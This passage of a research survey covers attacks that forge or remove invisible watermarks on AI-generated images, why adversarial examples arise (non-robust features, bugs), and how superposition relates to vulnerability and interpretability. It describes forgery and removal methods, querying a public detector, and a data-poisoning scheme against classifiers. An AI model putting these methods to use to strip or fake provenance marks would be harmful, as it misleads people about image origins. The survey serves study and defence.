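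*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) explains that the proof also requires that these small changes can lead from any sufficiently good picture to any other. The result may look nothing like the picture the attacker started with, which is a problem for someone who wants to remove the mark from a particular fake photograph, though not for someone who wants any unmarked picture of a cat.

Theory permits watermarks that are extremely robust to random noise, although it rules out ones that survive every patient attacker. For marks in binary outputs of fixed length, *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) shows that the best possible scheme survives independent random flips of just under half the bits, and that existing codes reach this limit.

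### Forging a mark without reading it

Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, studied an attacker with a single marked image and no access to the encoder or decoder. They trained a network to score clean photographs higher than ones with artificial patterns, and used it to estimate which part of the marked image was the watermark. They could then subtract the estimate to remove the watermark, or add it to another photograph to forge one. The network's training included no real watermarks, so marks that no person can read evidently still look unnatural enough for a network to detect.

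They tested four watermarks on 100 images each and reported the share of bits that the decoder read correctly. A short message is more likely to match by chance, so a forgery must match a larger share of its bits to count as successful. The threshold column below, calculated for this report, gives the share of bits that must match to keep false alarms below 0.1%, assuming each bit read from an unmarked image is a fair coin flip.

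| Watermark | Bits | Threshold | After forgery | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 32 | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| MBRS | 256 | 60% | 83% | 64% |
| TrustMark | 100 | 66% | 61% | 60% |
| Video Seal | 96 or 256 | 67% or 60% | 83% | 49% |

By this measure, forgery worked on CIN, MBRS and Video Seal but usually failed on TrustMark. Removal worked on TrustMark and Video Seal, but the average MBRS image would still count as marked after the attack. The thresholds are approximate because Gowal and colleagues warn that real decoders' bits do not behave like fair coin flips. The forged images differed from the clean ones by about 7 levels.

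Souček and colleagues think that how easily a watermark can be forged by copying depends on whether its decoder takes the image into account. Video Seal's encoder adapts its mark to each image, but its decoder mostly ignores the image and accepts a mark copied from another one. TrustMark's encoder and decoder both seem to depend on the image. Souček and colleagues recommend explicitly training decoders to reject marks copied from other images.

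The attack depended on training the preference network partly on adversarially perturbed images. Without them, the share of correct bits in forged Video Seal marks fell from 83% to 49%. Following the gradients of the network trained without them added checkerboard patterns to the image, while following those of the adversarially trained network made it visibly cleaner. This agrees with the earlier finding that adversarial training makes gradients easier for people to interpret.

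Watermarks can be forged even when they are not added directly to the pixels. Semantic watermarks, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, alter the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so they affect the whole composition. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2025), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) forged these marks using one marked image and an unrelated public model. They could either imprint the mark on an existing photograph or generate a new picture that carried it.

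Imprinting visibly damages the existing picture. According to *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026), successful forgeries of this type typically change colour values by more than 16 levels. Generating a new picture avoids the problem because there is no original to damage.

A watermark's resistance to removal is a poor predictor of its resistance to forgery. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) examined watermarks for generators that build an image piece by piece. Several were easy to remove but hard to forge. Another, BitMark, was exceptionally hard to remove, but attackers could forge it without access to the generator.

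### What secrecy protects

*SemBind* (2026) assumes, as security researchers usually do, that attackers know how a semantic watermark works and lack only its secret keys. A key stops attackers from composing a valid new message, but not from copying an existing one along with the signal that carries it. The attacks by Müller and colleagues don't need the key because they copy in this way.

To prevent forgers from copying a watermark onto other images, the mark has to depend on the image. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports that a black-box forgery reproduced 99.7% of the bits of a Gaussian Shading mark, but only 49.6% once the designers tied the mark to the image's content. *Reject and Report* (2026) combines this idea with a secret network that computes a summary of the image. Forgers who knew the design but not the secrets generated new images carrying a copied mark, and the detector accepted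 them at most 1.8% of the time.

*Reject and Report* also tested an optimised attack in which the forger uses a public network as a stand-in for the secret one. None of these forgeries passed when the detector cleaned each image with a light diffusion step before checking it. This is good evidence that keeping the network secret can prevent steering.

Secrecy protects much less against removal, since MarkNull needs neither the key nor the decoder. But it does block the easiest route, because Gowal and colleagues say that removal becomes particularly easy once the models are public and attackers can compute adversarial examples directly. They consider perfect security impossible, so their stated aim is to make attacks on the closed system too expensive at scale.

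Access to the decoder has since become much wider. In October 2025, only trusted testers could check images for SynthID marks. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its detector to everyone, and it also covers images from OpenAI and Nvidia models (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*). Anyone can now make the yes-or-no queries that oracle attacks rely on, and forgers can check whether their forgeries pass. Google can respond by limiting queries or monitoring them for suspicious sequences, a defence that Quiring and colleagues found only in watermarking.

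A public detector can also cause harm without any attacker. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the detector.

Updating the decoder is comparatively easy. Changing the encoder helps only with future images, because the old marks are already in circulation and the detector has to keep recognising them. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest a check that does not depend on the hidden code. The company keeps a compact record of each image it generates, and accepts a mark only if the picture also matches one of these records. A new photograph with a perfectly copied mark would fail this check, but the company would have to store every record for as long as it wanted the check to work.

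## Predictive patterns that people cannot see: non-robust features

Invisible changes to a photograph can fool an ordinary image classifier, even though nobody hid a message in the photographs used to train it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that those photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, whether or not people can see it. An attacker can then fool the classifier by altering such a pattern without visibly altering the picture.

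### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry something looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

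It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in natural images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show how such a feature can be both faint and very useful. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label $y$ 95% of the time, and $d$ weak ones, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Suppose, for illustration, that $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean and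 a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on that average.

An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label reverses the average, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because it averages out. More training data doesn't help against the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this model, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

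### A dataset rebuilt to hold only robust features

Real photographs don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter. They adversarially trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its representation $g(x)$, the activations just before its output layer. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent to solve

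$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

Each rebuilt image $x_r$ kept the label of $x$. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so anything left over from it should not help a classifier predict the label. They then trained a new classifier on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier as the filter.

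| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with robust classifier | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with ordinary classifier | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The budgets are $\ell_2$ norms. A budget of 0.5 allows a typical change of about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 per colour value.

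The difference between 48.2% and 0.8% is good evidence that vulnerability depends partly on the data. The two classifiers had the same kind of training and similar accuracy without an attack, but one learned from images that mostly lacked the fragile patterns.

This robustness is limited, however. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a classifier trained on such a dataset had 12.37% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks, with changes of up to 4 levels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.0% accuracy with changes of up to 8 levels, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier.

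Crawford and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset again, using the classifier trained on "robust" images as the filter. The new images mostly resembled their random starting images, as they do when the filter is an ordinary classifier. The classifier had apparently found non-robust patterns in images that were supposed to contain none. Filtering therefore removes only some of these patterns, and changing the data alone does not seem to be a practical defence.

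### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues' other main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. They took each training image, chose a target class and used PGD to find a small change that made an ordinary classifier output that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a picture of a dog labelled "frog". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

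The target class was random in one version and always the one after the original label in the list in the other. The table also gives results for a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

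Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With shifted labels, a classifier that learned only what people see would score 0%, because it would give every clean image the next class's label. So the 43.7% must come from something in the perturbations that also occurs in natural images of the target class. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

The random-label result is weaker evidence than the shifted-label result. A perturbation towards "cat" may make the image slightly more cat-like in ways people would recognise if the effect were larger, and a new classifier could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label data, but 6.8% after training on the shifted-label data. Robust features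 can therefore explain some of the 63.3% accuracy in the random-label experiment, but probably none of the 43.7% in the shifted-label one.

### How shared features explain transfer

Non-robust features also offer a simple explanation of transfer. If a faint pattern predicts "frog" in the data, networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn it. An attacker who adds the pattern to an image to fool one network will then often fool the others too.

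To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the shifted-label images, which they had made by attacking a network called ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from ResNet-50. This is expected if both effects depend on sharing ResNet-50's features, but five architectures are a small sample.

Universal perturbations fit this explanation less well. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that a new classifier learns much less from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones, even though universal perturbations can transfer well. How much a classifier can learn from a perturbation may therefore be an imperfect guide to how well the perturbation transfers.

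### Adversarial examples that carry no features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples do not depend on shared features at all. The attack targets a classifier $f$ but also uses ten other classifiers $f_i$, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

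This rewards an image that $f$ assigns to the target class $t$ while the other classifiers still give the correct label $y$. With changes of up to 8 levels, the attack fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time. When Nakkiran tested the same images on a newly trained classifier, only 0.8% produced the target label, compared with 52.1% of images made with ordinary PGD.

A new classifier trained on these images with shifted labels got only 2.5% of clean images right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images. It gave 75.9% of clean images the shifted label, which means it had learned from what people see in the pictures.

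Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 could then flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

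In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never meant to say all adversarial examples come from useful features. They make two points that seem right. The first is that fixing bugs in models will not be enough, because some attacks would still work by reversing patterns that predict the label. The second is that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other models, and training on them does not teach a model to classify ordinary images, which supports the link between transfer and shared features.

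Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty because every dataset has such features. For any robust feature, one can invent another function that agrees with it on every natural image but changes wildly on images just outside that set, and this function counts as useful and non-robust. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it does not undermine the shifted-label experiment. A new classifier trained on images with an invented feature flipped would learn nothing about clean images, whereas the one trained on the real perturbations scored 43.7% on them.

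### How often attacks use bugs

Crawford and colleagues call adversarial examples that do not use predictive patterns "adversarial bugs". To identify them, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their outputs. Call this average $\tilde f$. They then measure how much the attack changes it:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}}$$

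$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value near 1 means the attack also changes the class that the other copies assign to the image, while a value near 0 means the attack works only on the original network and is therefore a bug.

The table shows the percentage of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not increase its loss much. A dash means the study gives no figure.

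| Largest change (levels) | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit bugs, while strong ones almost always exploit features that other networks share. These proportions reflect what PGD tends to find rather than how many bugs exist. With a limit of 8 levels, only 0.2% of PGD's successes were bugs, but Nakkiran searched specifically for bugs under the same limit and found one for almost every image.

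The score is also limited because it treats a pattern as a real feature only if other copies of the network respond to it, so a predictive pattern that only one copy happened to learn would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues accept that features and bugs probably lie on a spectrum.

Still, the distinction seems to reflect a real difference. When adversarial images were randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured, as the training images had been, ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the correct label. An attacker who cannot control exactly how a system processes an image would therefore find these bugs much less useful.

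The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. SAM reduced the share of bugs, but the average change needed to manipulate the network's predictive features stayed at 0.013 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051. Removing bugs therefore does not stop attacks based on features. Bugs may have several causes, such as overfitting or overlap between features inside the network.

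### Do the patterns matter outside supervised learning?

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are real features at all. They argue that a truly useful pattern should help under many training methods, not just when a network learns from labels. They therefore tried three methods that learn without labels:

- Contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly.
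- Masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing parts of an image.
- Diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues trained each kind of network on the rebuilt datasets, then fitted a simple classifier to what it had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the methods, including ordinary supervised learning, was 0.791 for robust features but 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular training method.

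This comparison is somewhat biased against non-robust features. In the robust dataset, the visible object matches the label, but in the non-robust dataset the object comes from a random starting image and only a faint pattern matches the label. Training without labels does little to make a network rely on the faint pattern more than on the object. The low score may therefore be due to the pattern's faintness rather than a lack of information in it.

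Their transfer experiments avoid this problem. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The faint patterns a network relies on therefore seem to depend heavily on what it is trained to do. This limits the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it, because a pattern can be present in the data even if only some training methods use it.

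### Invisible patterns may be parts of visible ones

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, rather than statistical quirks of a dataset. For instance, a classifier might respond to the texture of a dog's nose. A faint trace of that texture added to a picture of a ship would look like noise to a person.

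To test this, they trained classifiers on mislabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that only non-robust features would be useful. They then tested these classifiers on images that had been rebuilt using a robust classifier and so should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should do no better than guessing.

Accuracy on these CIFAR-10 images was 21% to 23% with random labels, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. With permuted labels, where the visible content pushes the classifier towards wrong answers, accuracy was still 11% to 14%. On ImageNet animals, the permuted-label classifier scored 22% to 24%, compared with about 11% for guessing.

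The CIFAR-10 margins are small, and the test assumes that the rebuilt images contain only robust features. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that the images also contain non-robust ones. Springer and colleagues would expect this because they think one cannot keep a dog's nose while removing its texture. But an imperfect filter could also leave non-robust features in the images, so the experiment supports their view but does not prove it.

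They also found that attacks transfer best when the attacker builds them on a slightly robust network. Targeted attacks built on an ordinary network mostly failed on other architectures, but a small amount of adversarial training in the source network made them far more successful. An attacker who wants to control an unfamiliar classifier's output may therefore do better with patterns slightly closer to what people see.

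### Adversarial training and meaningful gradients

If ordinary classifiers are hard to understand because they use non-robust features, training that discourages those features should make them easier to understand. Gradients show which pixels most affect a classifier's answer. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers follow edges and other visible parts of the object rather than looking like noise, which supports this prediction. Large adversarial changes to a robust classifier's input also produced pictures that looked like the target class, while the same attack on an ordinary classifier only made the original picture noisier.

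Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a similar difference inside the network. They adjusted an image, $x_1$, until its representation matched that of an unrelated image, $x_2$, much as Ilyas and colleagues did to rebuild their datasets.

In an ordinary network, the adjusted image $x_1'$ looked almost the same as $x_1$, but its representation was nearly identical to that of $x_2$. Similarly, in the attack on CycleGAN, a map that looked unchanged produced a photograph the attacker had chosen. An attacker can therefore steer an ordinary classifier's internal representation as well as its answer, although nothing in the classifier's training rewards hiding images.

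In a robust network, $x_1'$ came to resemble $x_2$. When Engstrom and colleagues required the image to stay close to $x_1$, they could no longer match the representation. They could also see what an individual unit responded to by adjusting an image until the unit activated strongly. With the robust network, the adjusted images showed recognisable patterns without the extra smoothing that researchers normally need.

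A simple example shows why vulnerability and unreadable gradients might occur together. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier has a gradient proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it heavily weights directions in which the inputs vary little. The numbers below are illustrative.

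Let $\mu = (1, 0.1)$, with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second. The classes differ ten times more in the first direction, but the ordinary classifier's weights are 1 and 100. It is 99.95% accurate, but a change of 0.11 flips its answer on a typical input. Robust training acts as if the inputs varied more in every direction. With one moderate setting in the paper's formula, the weights become 0.38 and 0.10. Flipping the answer then takes a change of 0.99, but accuracy falls to 85%. The gradient now points roughly along the visible difference between the classes. The ordinary classifier's heavy weight on a faint but reliable direction made it easy to attack and also made its gradient hard to recognise.

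### When the link holds

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, report that training classifiers with random noise or with a penalty on large gradients also produces meaningful gradients, much as adversarial training does. Their explanation is that a change leading away from realistic images should affect the output less than a change leading towards other realistic images. They prove that, for very small random changes, a classifier has this property exactly when its gradients point towards other realistic images. They also distinguish weak, intermediate and excessive robustness, and find that gradients are most meaningful at the intermediate level.

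Srinivas and colleagues also cite work on the reverse effect, in which training a classifier to have meaningful gradients made it more robust. This is weaker evidence for the common-cause hypothesis than it might look, because PGD builds its attack from the same gradient that researchers display to judge whether the classifier is readable. Training that changes the gradient will therefore tend to affect both the attack and the judgment of readability.

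It is less clear that people understand robust classifiers better in any broader sense. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims about these classifiers' similarity to human vision rest mostly on visualisations. A picture can look convincing without helping anyone predict what the classifier will do. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that vision models with more human-like representations are not always more robust, although tests of whether a model prefers texture to shape predict robustness well. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers still classify many images differently from people.

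### Illegible without being a message

A non-robust feature is hard for people to read, but it is not normally a covert encoding. In CycleGAN, one generator encodes a signal and the other learns to decode it. A classifier only detects a pattern that was already in the photograph because of how animals look and how cameras work, and nobody put it there to communicate.

Separately trained HiDDeN watermarking networks learn different codes, because any code works if the decoder can read it. A classifier's patterns are more constrained because they have to predict labels in the data, so they are more likely to transfer between networks. Adversarial bugs, like HiDDeN's codes, usually work on only one network, but they carry no information that the network was trained to use.

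An attacker can still use non-robust features to carry messages. In the shifted-label experiment, PGD in effect wrote a label into each image, and a new classifier learned to predict that label from the perturbation. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could also corrupt training data this way, by perturbing every training image towards the next class but keeping its correct label. The new classifier would then associate each class's faint pattern with the label of the class before it. Nakkiran reasons from the original result that the classifier would give clean CIFAR-10 images this chosen wrong label 43.7% of the time, even though every image and label in the training set looked correct.

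Non-robust features are also harder to remove than a hidden message. An engineer can change the part of CycleGAN's objective that rewards hiding information, but a classifier uses non-robust features because they help it perform its intended task. Training it not to use them usually lowers its accuracy.

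## Features that share dimensions: superposition and interference

Some adversarial examples work on only one network, so patterns in the data cannot explain all of them. Part of the weakness must come from how an individual network stores what it has learned. A leading candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. This sharing could also make neurons hard to interpret, which makes superposition the most specific proposal so far for a common cause of both problems.

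In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, that a network represents as a direction in its activations. People may or may not recognise the property.

### Why networks let features overlap

A layer with $m$ neurons outputs $m$ numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in $m$-dimensional space. At most $m$ directions in that space can all be at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $m$, so a layer can represent far more features if their directions overlap slightly.

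Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When most features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

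*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a simpler case to show why rarity matters. Two features are each present independently with probability $p$, and the network stores both in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder can read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. It fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. The expected squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ if the network stores one feature and ignores the other, so sharing is better when $p$ is below one half.

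This decoder has to treat positive and negative numbers differently. Neural networks do this with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. Researchers often look for features with linear probes, so they could conclude that a network barely represents a feature that it can decode almost perfectly.

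### How other features leak into a readout

Let the network represent feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and let $a_i$ be how strongly that feature is active. The layer's activations are the sum

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

To read feature $j$, the next layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$. This term is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other.

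Few features are active at once on natural inputs, so interference stays small, and a ReLU can remove what remains. An attacker isn't limited to natural combinations and can slightly raise or lower many unrelated features so that the small errors all push the readout in the same direction.

Shi and colleagues review a bound showing that if $d$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, their squared overlaps add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 400, or 4 per feature. If the overlap is spread evenly, an attacker can move a feature's readout by $2\varepsilon$ with a change of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ to the 99 other features, twice as far as with a change of the same size to the feature itself. A random change of that size, spread over all 100 features, typically moves the readout by only about $0.22\varepsilon$, so a network in superposition can be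 robust to noise and still be easy to attack.

### Five classes in a plane

The pentagon is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose a classifier has five classes, whose directions sit at 72-degree steps in a plane. The input supplies an amount of evidence $e_i$ for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The score of class $j$ is its readout:

$$s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{5} e_i\cos\left(72^\circ\,(i-j)\right)$$

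Each class overlaps with its neighbours by $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.309$ and with the classes two steps away by $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.809$, so evidence for it also raises its neighbours' scores and lowers the scores of the classes two steps away.

The input starts with evidence of 1.0 for class 1 and 0.8 for class 2. The attacker then adds 0.13 of evidence for class 3.

| Class | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
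|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.247 | 1.0 | 1.142 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.109 | 0.8 | 1.149 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.562 | 0.13 | −0.432 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.456 | 0 | −1.416 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.338 | 0 | −0.443 |

Class 2 now has the highest score, although class 1 still has the most evidence and the attacker did not change the evidence for either class. Class 3 is next to class 2 and two steps from class 1, so evidence for class 3 raises class 2's score and lowers class 1's. Class 3's own score never comes close to the highest. If the five directions were at right angles, each score would equal the evidence for its class, and the attacker's change would not affect the answer.

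### Unreadable neurons without interference

When a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, which may be unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. This overlap between features also lets an attacker use one feature to disturb another, so superposition seems to explain both polysemantic neurons and this vulnerability.

But polysemantic neurons can also occur without any overlap between features. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two neurons each store one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of this kind of vulnerability.

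Conversely, the pentagon classifier is easy to attack even though anyone who knows the five directions can follow its entire computation. Superposition makes a network hard to interpret one neuron at a time, but it doesn't necessarily make the network as a whole hard to understand.

### Changing superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis extended this work with networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and rebuild them:

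$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

They trained 30 networks on data in which the features ranged from always present to present 10% of the time. To measure superposition, they summed the squared entries of $W$ and divided by the number of dimensions. The result is roughly the number of represented features per dimension, because a network usually gives each feature it represents a direction of length close to 1. The attack could change each input by 10% of the average input's length, and they measured its success by how much worse it made the reconstruction.

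Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. The correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99 when attacks were built directly from the known geometry, as Elhage and colleagues had done.

Gorton and Lewis changed superposition only indirectly, by changing the data, which also changes how many features are active during the attack. They argue that this should make the networks with more superposition look safer, because fewer of their ReLUs pass the attacker's gradient. Their other experiment avoids this problem by retraining the networks on the same data, with equal parts clean and adversarial examples. Both vulnerability and superposition fell. In the pair of networks they examined closely, interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

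Two results did not fit the simple account. Vulnerability dipped when networks arranged features in opposite pairs, possibly because activating one feature in a pair can only lower the other's readout, so ReLU blocks many false activations. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

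Bereska and colleagues point out another weakness of this measure of superposition. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the result, so a network that merely shrank its weights would appear to have less superposition. Elimadi repeated the experiment and also counted the features whose directions had almost vanished. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features at all four levels of rarity tested, but Elimadi chose those levels from the range where this happens consistently.

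In a further test, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. This result was almost inevitable because the attacker could completely erase or fake any weak feature. The strong features determine the length of the average input, which sets the attacker's budget at roughly five times the largest value a weak feature can take. A network trained against such attacks therefore gains little by keeping the weak features.

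### Sparse autoencoders and a real image classifier

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero for any given input:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}z, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-x'\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

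The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises having many nonzero entries in $z$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of a candidate feature. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of the image classifier ResNet18, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with progressively larger changes to the images. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer features to untangle should be easier to reconstruct. They say they have no other hypothesis for the difference.

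Adversarial training makes a classifier ignore many fine patterns, so another plausible explanation is that its activations vary in fewer ways. An autoencoder would then reconstruct the activations more easily, whether or not the remaining features overlap.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. In one synthetic test that Shi and colleagues review, an autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions built into the data. Recovery was almost complete when the data was generated differently and matches were counted by a different rule.

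Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features in 100,000 images before and after an attack. In the last layer they examined, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351. In earlier layers it raised the count by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. One would expect these increases if an attack works by activating many interfering features at once.

However, a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step left the count in the last layer at 128. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD being stronger, but they give no success rates for the two attacks on these images. They also did not test random noise, so any sufficiently unusual activations might increase the autoencoder's feature count.

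Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary check on a version of CLIP, another image model. They attacked images until the model got every one wrong, then replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Accuracy recovered to only 1% or 2% at three of the four layers tested and 11% at the other. The attack therefore acts mostly through directions that the autoencoder can represent, rather than through the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct.

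### Adversarial training can also add features

Bereska and colleagues also applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18, and got a different answer. They computed each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and from these shares an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If ten features are equally active, $F$ is 10. If one feature dominates, $F$ is close to 1.

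Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 cut this number by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, a network that became more robust should not have up to four times as many features in the same space.

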